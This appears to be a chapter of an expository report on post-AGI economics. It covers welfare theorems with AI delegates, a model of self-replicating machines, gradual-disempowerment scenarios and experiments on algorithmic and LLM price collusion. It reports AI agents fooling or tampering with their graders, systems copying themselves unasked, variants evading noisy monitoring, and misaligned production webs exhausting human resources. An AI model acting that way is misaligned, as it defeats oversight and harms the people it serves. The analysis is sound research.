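Unlike Kantorovich's result, which is about production, the first welfare theorem covers a whole economy. Under strict conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Perrier (2026) sets out the conditions in *Post-AGI Economies*. There must be a market for everything that affects people's welfare, no buyer or seller can be large enough to move prices, and nobody's actions may affect others outside the price system. People must also have well-defined preferences and always want a little more of something.

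The proof starts from a rearrangement that makes one woman better off and nobody worse off. Her new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as the old one. The new baskets together therefore cost more than the old ones. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable total output possible at current prices, so the economy cannot supply the new baskets.

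The proof relies on the woman buying what she prefers, and an AI agent that shops for her may choose something else. Hadfield and Koh argue that such mistakes don't distort prices if buyers are small and the mistakes cancel out. But if agents in the tutoring economy consistently overvalue tutoring and bid 6 for it where their users would pay only 5, the shadow price of electricity rises from 2.5 to 3. A household that does its own shopping and would pay 2.8 for a loaf then no longer gets one. A seller could produce the same effect on purpose by manipulating the agents.

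Distorted choices by AI buyers can also benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which these distortions push market prices down, and consumers can come out ahead despite the mistakes. Theory does not settle whether the distortion helps or harms consumers. A later section covers experiments that measured AI shoppers' errors.

### Machines that copy their own software

In these models machines make goods for people to buy. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, consider machines that also make more machines. Their economy has a fixed supply of electricity, hardware that lasts for one production cycle, and a consumption good. Output can be new hardware or consumption goods, and people own the firms and the electricity.

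A simple production function shows how this works. With H units of hardware and E units of electricity, let output be 4HE/(H + E), and fix E at 1. (This simplification breaks one technical assumption of the paper, that the first sliver of any input is infinitely productive. Here it yields 4 times its own size, which is enough for the argument to work.) People consume whatever remains after replacing the hardware:

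consumption = 4H/(H + 1) − H

People's consumption is largest when H, the amount of hardware, is 1. Output is then 2, of which 1 unit replaces the hardware and people consume the other. More hardware raises output but takes more output to replace. At 3 units of hardware, output is 3 and replacement uses all of it, so people consume nothing.

The paper then adds software that determines how each machine divides its output. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. The efficient machine is type 1, which uses 1 unit of electricity to make one replacement and one unit of the consumption good. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets. Ely and Szentes say this appears to be the best case for humans, because machines "can be unplugged."

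The stability test uses an idea from evolutionary biology. If a copying error produces a few machines of a different type, and these multiply faster than the existing machines, the equilibrium is unstable. The result depends on how well buyers can tell the machines apart.

When machines are transparent, each type sells at its own price. Every equilibrium is then efficient, and some are stable. For example, a variant might make 1.1 copies of itself when buyers will pay nothing for machines of its type. At full power it makes 0.9 units of the consumption good and 1.1 worthless copies, while the electricity costs 1. Its owner would lose 0.1, so he leaves it unplugged. If buyers instead paid 1 for a machine of any type, the owner would break even and might run the variant at full power, in which case it would spread. Transparency makes it possible to contain the variant, but prices still have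 to penalise it.

When machines are opaque, all of them sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity. The variant then grows by 10% per cycle while the efficient machines only replace themselves. If it starts as one machine in a million, it makes up about 1% of the stock after 97 cycles. The efficient equilibrium is therefore unstable. The economy has one other equilibrium, with 3 units of hardware and no consumption. It is stable because each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity, enough to make exactly one unit of output, and no variant can make more than one copy of itself with that much electricity.

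Ely and Szentes prove which resting points are stable but do not trace the path between them, though the example gives some idea of it. Suppose every machine in the efficient economy is of type 1.1 and all share the electricity equally.

| Cycle | Hardware | Total output | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.89 | 0.03 |
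| 11 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0 |

A 10% bias is enough to end human consumption within 11 cycles, because each generation has more machines than the last, which leaves less electricity for each one. Total output rises by almost half over the same period, so a statistic that counted new machines as final demand would show a boom.

### Why a small amount of noise is enough

Real buyers are between the two extremes, since they cannot read a machine's software but can observe what it does. In the third case, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, and the price of each copy can depend on that reading. The noise lies between −a and a. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes one copy, so all readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a, and any reading above 1 + a must come from a variant.

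To be as hard on variants as possible, suppose that buyers destroy all the copies that come with such a reading. A machine making h copies escapes detection with probability G(1 + a − h), where G(x) is the chance that the noise is no greater than x. Its growth factor per cycle is

h × G(1 + a − h)

For the efficient machine this equals 1. A variant that makes slightly more than one copy has an advantage proportional to the excess. The risk of detection grows more slowly at first, because a reading goes out of range only when the noise is close to its upper limit, which is very rare. If the noise is most often near zero and tapers off evenly towards both limits, halving the excess halves the variant's advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. However precise the readings, some variant is close enough to the efficient machine to grow. Ely and Szentes conclude that, unless transparency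 is perfect, the only stable equilibrium has no human consumption.

The table works out some cases with noise of this tapering kind.

| Noise range | Copies the variant makes | Chance of detection per cycle | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1.1 | 0.5% | 1.09 |
| ±0.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| ±0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| ±0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 1.00005 |

More precise readings greatly slow the process without changing the final outcome. The fastest variant takes about 140 cycles to double its numbers when readings are accurate to ±0.1, and about 14,000 when they are accurate to ±0.01. If a cycle lasted a month, 14,000 cycles would take more than a thousand years.

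### What the result depends on

The proof requires the probability of a reading error to fall smoothly to zero at the limits of its range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the variant making 1.01 copies would be caught 5% of the time, and its growth factor would be 0.96. Harsh enough pricing would then contain every variant. Whether small deviations spread therefore depends on how often buyers see the largest possible errors, which no one has measured for AI systems.

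The buyers in the model also believe, oddly, that every machine is efficient, so they treat any reading within the range as confirmation. Machines with readings of 1.00 and 1.09 therefore fetch the same price, though a buyer who knew that variants existed would pay less for the second. If the noise follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, no reading is out of range and monitoring has no effect.

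Nobody in the model tracks a family of machines over time. With noise of ±0.1, a single reading can't reliably distinguish a machine that makes 1.01 copies from one that makes exactly 1, but the average of about 1,500 readings could, with an error rate of about one in a million. A registry that pooled the readings of all of one machine's descendants would have that many after about 430 cycles, when the family would number about eight.

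The model seems least like real software in how it treats copying. The variants arise from an error in uploading the code, and each then reproduces itself perfectly. A routine checksum would catch such an error at once, even if engineers didn't understand the code. Firms could also wipe one new machine in a hundred at random and load a verified master copy. The fastest variant in the ±0.1 case would then gain 0.5% and lose 1% in each cycle, and would die out.

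These remedies work only if someone has a master copy worth restoring. That is less likely when developers train each generation of AI afresh, with help from the previous one, because the new software is supposed to differ from the old. A bias towards making more machines could then enter with an improvement that buyers want. This version of the threat is harder to dismiss, and Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI in training AI as a present-day example of what they mean.

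The model also leaves out any collective response. Firms cannot recall a machine they have sold, sellers are not liable for what the copies do, and no government acts when consumption falls. In the table of cycles, people would see their consumption drop by more than half within eight cycles. In the final state, electricity and machines are free, so anyone able to write honest software and install it on a machine could make consumption goods at no cost. The model rules this out by assuming people cannot modify the software.

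Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes. One is to drop constant returns to scale, so that rising costs limit the machines' reproduction. The fixed supply of electricity already limits it, but at 3 units of hardware, which leaves nothing for people. The post also points out that humans' only strategy is to destroy a variant when they detect it, and suggests better contracts between people and machines. Such contracts need machines that respond to incentives, but the machines in this model just follow a number. Contracts that make sellers liable would fit the model better.

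Although some of the model's omissions favour its pessimistic result, at least one does the opposite. The model treats noise in the readings as random, but a real system might influence its own readings. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a 2026 test at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. A buyer relying on readings from such machines would face a worse problem than random error.

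### Breeding and its limits

Some philosophers reject the comparison with natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to a related argument, that competition among AI companies will produce selfish and domineering systems. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to copy, sell and discontinue, so they regard AI as domesticated.

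They use aviation to argue that a competitive market can select for safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and a better understanding of physics also made flying safer. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

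This reply works better against the idea of AI escaping into the wild than against Ely and Szentes's model, in which people already act as breeders. They decide which machines get electricity, but biased variants spread anyway because buyers can't see a small enough bias. Real breeders, unlike the buyers in the model, can go back and remove a line that turns out badly. Boudry and Friederich concede that selection without understanding is risky, and give the example of potato breeders who have sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident, but people still grow potatoes because farmers could drop the bad varieties.

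The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that breeders' methods are good enough for AI. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions.

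Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always selected on outward traits and knew nothing of genetics for most of history. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. A farmer who misjudged one bull lost some calves, while a company can run millions of copies of one AI system, so a rare fault can appear in many places at once. The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in a statement on the biologists' work, calls for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

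Lo and Zhao formally model the breeder's role. Each running copy of an AI system either helps people and replicates less, or devotes all its resources to replicating. Copies from one lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can bring them all down, and people then choose which to restore. Making humanity richer does not by itself favour helpful lineages, because unhelpful ones benefit just as much. But if people mostly restore the copies that helped them, helping improves a lineage's chances of recovering from shared failures, and selection can favour it.

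Selection stops favouring any help to people if their choices fall below a minimum accuracy or if the systems become capable enough to restore themselves. Accuracy is also hard to maintain, because checking which systems helped takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person would rather leave it to others. Penalties work only within limits, because very heavy ones make faking compliance or evading control more worthwhile than complying.

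Lo and Zhao's model requires only moderately accurate human judgement, while Ely and Szentes's requires perfect judgement. Much of the difference comes from what people are judging. In Lo and Zhao's model a copy either helped or did not, and people can often tell which. In Ely and Szentes's model a variant can be arbitrarily close to honest, and the closest variants are the hardest to remove. The machines' dependence on people also protects people more in Lo and Zhao's model. AI systems that cannot restore themselves weaken as the human population shrinks, so they cannot drive it to zero. The machines in Ely and Szentes's economy depend on people for all their electricity, yet human consumption still ends at zero.

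### A welfare theorem for autonomous systems

Perrier instead asks under what conditions the first welfare theorem would hold in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The original theorem divides the world into people, who choose and whose welfare counts, and tools, which neither choose nor have welfare that counts. Perrier adds delegates, which choose on behalf of someone else, and leaves open whether some AI systems might have welfare of their own. Perrier's theorem has seven conditions. Perrier gives detailed examples of failure for the third, fourth and fifth, and the other examples in the table are illustrations.

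| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Society settles whose welfare counts before trading starts | A court grants an AI system legal standing halfway through |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | Nobody knows who owns a shopper's data |
| A delegate wants what its user wants, or charges for the difference correct its choices | A shopping agent learns its user's tastes from poor feedback |
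| Nobody can manipulate others' beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing rules | An AI service shapes what its customers pay attention to |
| Every sale prices in origin, quality, liability and alignment | Genuine and fake certificates sell at the same price |
| Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best they can afford | One AI company is large enough to set prices |
| Welfare changes smoothly, and everyone always wants a little more of something | A person has everything that money can buy |

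Under these conditions, the original proof still holds for a longer list of goods that includes rights as well as bread. The woman whose agent shops for her would again have the best basket she can afford. In Ely and Szentes's opaque economy, which lacks the fifth condition, buyers pay the same for machines that behave differently. The theorem does not explain how to meet that condition, which may be the hardest of the seven for AI systems that nobody fully understands.

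Perrier also derives a limit on how much welfare a user can lose by delegating to a poor agent. Suppose the agent's score for a basket never differs from the user's welfare by more than D, for any basket the user can afford. The user then loses at most 2D by letting the agent choose, because at worst the agent overrates the basket it buys by D and underrates the best one by D. For example, an agent whose scores are always within 3 points of its user's welfare leaves her at most 6 points worse off than the best basket would. The calculation assumes that the agent's score and the user's welfare are on the same scale, which is difficult to check for a real person.

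The conditions are sufficient, but Perrier does not claim they are necessary. If one fails, the market outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Efficiency also depends on whose welfare counts. If machines' welfare counted, an economy that left people with nothing could be efficient, because giving people anything might make some machine worse off. Counting only people's welfare would not guarantee them a decent living either. If a few owners held all the electricity and everyone else had nothing, the economy could meet all seven conditions and be efficient, because any transfer to the others would make the owners worse off.

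## Scenario arguments about the loss of human influence

The models in the last two sections describe economies that are already automated, but they don't explain how a society in which people earn wages, run firms and vote would reach that point. Several writers have tried to fill this gap with scenarios, which set out a series of events and give a reason for each one. A scenario can show that a bad outcome could happen without anyone intending it, and it can reveal which step the others depend on. But it doesn't measure anything, and its details can make it seem more likely than it is. If six events must all happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole series is about 26%.

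### How the economy could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets serve people partly because firms need their labour, and that this is easy to overlook because firms have always needed it. They also explain how that need could disappear.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does a bookkeeper's sums, but she still decides which sums to do. If AI can make those decisions too, she has no harder job to move to. In a model by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), computers can do all economically valuable work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero as computing power grows. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, so people could still earn something while the economy grew thousands of times larger.

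Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make firms adopt AI even if their managers have doubts. A company whose staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. AI is also easier to expand, because training a person takes years and copying a program takes only computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, while few such costs applied to AI when their paper appeared in early 2025. Students and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which makes people easier to replace.

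In these scenarios, households lose most of their spending power unless governments redistribute more than they ever have. They also lose their influence as workers, because AI could fill the jobs that people refuse and do the work of strikers. If managers delegate hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers to AI, it may make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise.

The claim that competition puts firms with human oversight at a disadvantage is the easiest part of the argument to test, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurements for it. Researchers could compare firms in one industry that use the same AI but differ in whether a person must approve its decisions. If the firms requiring approval lost market share even after the others had paid for their mistakes, that would support the claim. If insurers and customers favored the firms requiring approval, the argument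 would fail at an early step, at least in that industry.

### From lost influence to lost necessities

People in relative disempowerment may live comfortably, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, competition for land, energy and raw materials could make their disempowerment absolute. Suppose a family lives on dividends that grow by 3% a year and spends 30% of them on food, heating and rent. If AI companies bid for the same land and energy, and the price of these necessities rises by 8% a year, the necessities take up the family's whole income after about 25 years, even though that income has doubled. The economy has probably grown much more by then.

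Kulveit and colleagues add that as human customers become a smaller part of the market, firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. The effects could vary by product. Entertainment and medical advice might be almost free, because they mainly need computing, while food becomes expensive.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the outcome depends on which grows faster, people's incomes or the price of what they need. AI might also make farming so productive that food needs much less land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write that the owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income, a share that shows few signs of rising. They expect it to stay low for a long time, but presumably to approach 100% if machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and factories. A lasting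 rise in that share, along with food and energy prices that grew faster than the incomes of people without jobs, would be good evidence that the change from relative to absolute disempowerment had begun. A local jump in electricity prices near new data centres would be much weaker evidence, since grids can expand to meet the demand.

### Companies that own one another

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander told an earlier version of this story in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries end up in a car that takes a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software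 and robots, each time for good business reasons. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

In Alexander's scenario, people lose their wages, as in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and also stop being shareholders in firms. They could lose control of firms even if nobody took their property. Suppose four AI-run companies each own 20% of the other three, and people own the remaining 40% of each. If the companies paid out everything they received, people would end up with all the profits, because each company would pass on what it got from the others. But the AIs running the companies would outvote people 60 to 40 at every shareholders' meeting, and could vote to pay out nothing.

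Alexander doubted his own story. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones to people or to companies that sold to people, so every company should ultimately serve people. By the same reasoning, he suggested with a question mark, people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". A steel maker and a maker of mining robots could trade only with each other forever, like the two-good economy described earlier, but nobody would have a reason to set up such a loop.

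He thought it could still happen by accident, through long supply chains in which each company slightly misjudges what its customers want. If each of a hundred layers preserved 99% of the purpose of the one before, and the errors all added up, only 37% of the original purpose would remain. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, and companies at the far end would still lose money if no customer anywhere wanted the result.

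Someone could measure how much of this has happened by tracing chains of ownership upwards through company registers and counting the votes that no living person can direct. If that number stayed close to zero as AI took over management, Alexander's doubt would look justified.

### Too useful to switch off

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why trying to shut down a runaway economy might not work. In his story, software first helps managers and then replaces them, because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this group the production web.

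In one scenario, companies in an automated economy sell cheap products that people like. Lawyers cannot build a case against the companies, because competition law requires evidence of harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. The companies' own directors cannot tell whether the software is serving people or only placating them. By the time governments want to close the companies, they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them. In the end the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and the machines do not.

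Critch wrote several versions of the scenario. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, engineers go first. The companies either abandon banks for digital currencies or use banks that have automated themselves. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because each includes competitive pressure to produce more. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person may wander off or change places with the leader without changing where the group is going.

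This partly answers the arithmetic about six events, since an outcome that can happen in many ways is more likely than any one of them. But all of Critch's versions share some steps, and the probabilities of those steps still have to be multiplied together. In each version, the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training. If the software pursued what shareholders wanted, full automation would not by itself lead it to use up the oxygen that shareholders breathe. The scenario therefore depends on both competition and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its owners intend.

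Governments could test the claim about dependence while the stakes are low, by ordering a large automated supplier to stop for a few days and seeing whether its customers can manage without it. If the claim about weak regulation is right, countries with strict rules on AI will lose investment and then relax them. If strict countries kept both their rules and their industry, Critch's version with competing countries would be much less convincing.

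### The reply that people will own the capital

Many critics think that none of this matters much if people own the machines. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If human labour loses its value, the income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them better than any fund manager today. If AI systems earned wages, anyone could add computers and run more copies, so competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything they earned above that cost.

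Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises a similar argument. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return and keeps the same share of the world's wealth. Inequality would freeze, but people as a group would lose nothing. Davidson expects economic power to end up with a small number of people.

The main rebuttal is historical. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of Europe's capital and much of its political power, and factories and railways needed capital. Landowners still lost their dominance within a century or two. Their knowledge of farming did not help them predict the returns on a cotton mill. Many of the new firms also started small and grew by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in early. Kulveit made a similar point about AI in his reply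 to Davidson, arguing that it is hard to own a share of everything in a radically changing economy. Differences in returns compound quickly. If new private companies returned 30% a year and funds open to the public returned 20%, an investment in the funds would be worth half as much as an equal investment in the private companies in under nine years.

This rebuttal has a gap, because other people overtook the landowners and kept the profits from steam engines. The precedent shows that one group of owners can lose its position to another, but people as a whole would lose theirs only if AI systems, or organisations that no person controls, could keep wealth and reinvest it. (The section on regulation covers whether the law allows this.) Most of the landowners' descendants also live better than their ancestors did, so the precedent fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

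One of Kulveit's co-authors, answering Davidson on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most Americans and Canadians at the time could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. But as Davidson replied, such barriers favour the people who are allowed to invest, and they exclude AI systems at least as much as they exclude other people.

To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much of each year's new wealth goes to existing owners, to new human founders and to organisations that no person can redirect. Growth in the second group would repeat the pattern of the Industrial Revolution. Only sustained growth in the third would support the claim that people in general are losing control.

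### The dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted and ask which humans would own everything. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as owners built up capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%. They argue that under full automation, machines would no longer need workers, so adding more machines would not lower the return enough to stop capital's share from approaching 100%.

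The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, exceeding the highest national figure on record for income, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. In practice, people hold different mixes of assets. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, which doesn't help build robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

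The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), thinks these arguments rest on an extreme case. Labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital keeps growing without limit. Capital keeps growing only if investors earn enough to compensate them for waiting and for the value their equipment loses as it becomes outdated. With 3% for waiting and 30% for depreciation, which Albrecht considers plausible for the latest AI hardware, every additional machine would have to return more than 33% a year, forever. Otherwise investment levels off. Capital's share might then reach 70% or 80%, and people would keep some of the influence that comes from being needed. Data on the returns from AI equipment, net of its falling resale value, would test this. If returns stayed far above what investors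 require after the stock of equipment had grown many times over, Albrecht's limit would look distant.

Other critics think that Trammell and Patel did not go far enough. *Dos Capital*, a reply in the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists their assumptions, including that people stay in control of their investments when AI is far more capable than they are, and that property rights last indefinitely. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who thinks a superintelligent AI would care about human ownership about as much as the sea would. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit argues that a property right is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company, and that it works only as long as the state can and will enforce it. He also suggests that AI might change what people want as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants, so people could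 keep their money and still have no influence.

Kulveit adds that if an analysis ignores ten crucial questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each, its overall chance of being right is only 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of his own scenario that are both necessary and uncertain, which is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts from either side.

One part of Trammell and Patel's essay weakens the premise of human ownership. They expect an ever larger share of income to go to foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly. Alexander had imagined a philanthropist who endows an automated organisation to support research in mathematics. Its wealth would appear to be human-owned because a person provided it, but after the founder's death it might be impossible to spend it on anything else. If such organisations also reinvested almost everything, their share would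 grow at the expense of people who spend, as the share of the more frugal economy did in the earlier comparison. Foundations in many countries publish accounts, so researchers could track this wealth and check how often courts or trustees let someone change its purpose.

### AI systems that act for their owners

Critch's story depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on it too or end with a few people holding most of the power. He doubts that dozens of leaders of governments and AI companies, each with a truthful and highly capable adviser, would fail to notice that they were losing control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

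In the comments, Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned with. He expects AI at a ministry or large company to serve the institution, which is not the same as serving the people nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority collects customs duties in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in setting or spending them. Another commenter objected that English kings lost power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolt. This history is closer to an AI takeover than to gradual drift, which weakens Kulveit's analogy but not his question about whom the AI serves.

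Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In it, about 20 AI companies compete for customers who prefer assistants that flatter them, so truthful AI gradually loses the market. People let AI keep more and more of what it produces and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely. Researchers could test part of this scenario now by giving AI assistants tasks where the user's interest conflicts with the provider's, recording which one the assistant serves, and seeing whether users pay more for an assistant that tells them unwelcome things.

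### Whether governments and voters would step in

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, reinvests all her earnings, and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country has twice as much of her capital as the other after about eight years. At 100%, it takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore call for a global tax on capital. As an example of successful international enforcement, they cite the United States' 2010 threat to put a 30% tax on US payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, which led Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. That would be harder to repeat against a tax haven whose economy had outgrown everyone else's.

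Albrecht objects that people would still save less under a worldwide tax, leaving fewer machines per worker and lower wages for as long as production still needs workers. *Dos Capital* points out that if the economy became as rich as Trammell and Patel imagine, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, provided whoever held power chose to collect it.

Kulveit expects that choice to become less likely. He argues that people would depend more on the state if they lived on dividends or benefits. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The state would also depend less on its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing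 soldiers, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose that reason. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test, with mixed results. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while Saudi Arabia has remained a monarchy. A better test would track whether benefits and voting rights weaken over time as governments get a smaller share of their revenue from wage taxes.

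Davidson's last reply is that people would see the problem coming, because gradual change gives them time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect public concern, but they answer that the economy, culture and politics affect one another, so companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on changing laws and opinions before any limits pass. Davidson's view would be seriously weakened if large majorities wanted a particular limit on automation for years and elected politicians who promised it, but still did not get it because too many businesses and households could no longer do without the systems it would restrict.

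## Experiments with AI buyers, sellers and price-setters

The scenarios in the last section depend on how AI systems behave when they trade with people and with one another. Researchers have begun to test this in small artificial markets, where they can change one thing at a time, such as what data a pricing program receives or which model bargains for whom. The results bear on whether competition among machines would keep serving buyers and whether people would notice if it stopped doing so.

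### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Two shops selling similar goods would both earn more if both charged more, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Managers who agree to stop undercutting have formed a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. In algorithmic collusion, pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement between people.

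Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can reach this result by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning. For every situation (here, the prices both firms charged last time) and every price it could charge next, such a program stores a number, Q, which is its estimate of all the profit that will follow. It usually picks the price with the highest Q and sometimes tries another at random. After each period it revises the number for the price it chose:

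new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. The program starts with no information about demand or its rival. But the last term credits later profits to the price that led to them, so the program can learn that a price cut tends to bring several periods of low profit.

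The demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used, which later researchers copied, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Each product costs 1 to make. Scaled to a market of 100 customers, a firm charging p against a rival charging r sells

100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1)

The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. In the table, firm A cuts its price, firm B responds, and then both raise their prices again. These prices are invented for illustration, and the profits are calculated from the formula.

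| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1: A cuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| 2: B punishes | 1.50 | 1.50 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 6: back to the start | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

The cut earns A about 7 more than usual in period 1 but costs it about 21 over the next four periods. A program that gives enough weight to future earnings will learn not to cut its price, and customers will keep paying 30% more than the competitive price.

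Calvano and colleagues' programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the firms had different costs or demand, when the number of firms changed and when the market was uncertain.

Some economists suspect a simpler cause than punishment. Hadfield and Koh describe work suggesting that programs end up with high prices because they stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Forcing them to experiment more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. If that is the main reason, better software would remove the high prices, but if punishment is the main reason, better software might keep prices high more reliably.

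### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, come already trained, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

Two copies of the model, one for each firm, set prices for 300 periods. Each received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written the period before. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was a machine.

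Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. One told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions, but were much higher with the first, and the firms' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. The agents in that group answered correctly when asked whether lower prices increase sales, so they already had the information in the reminder.

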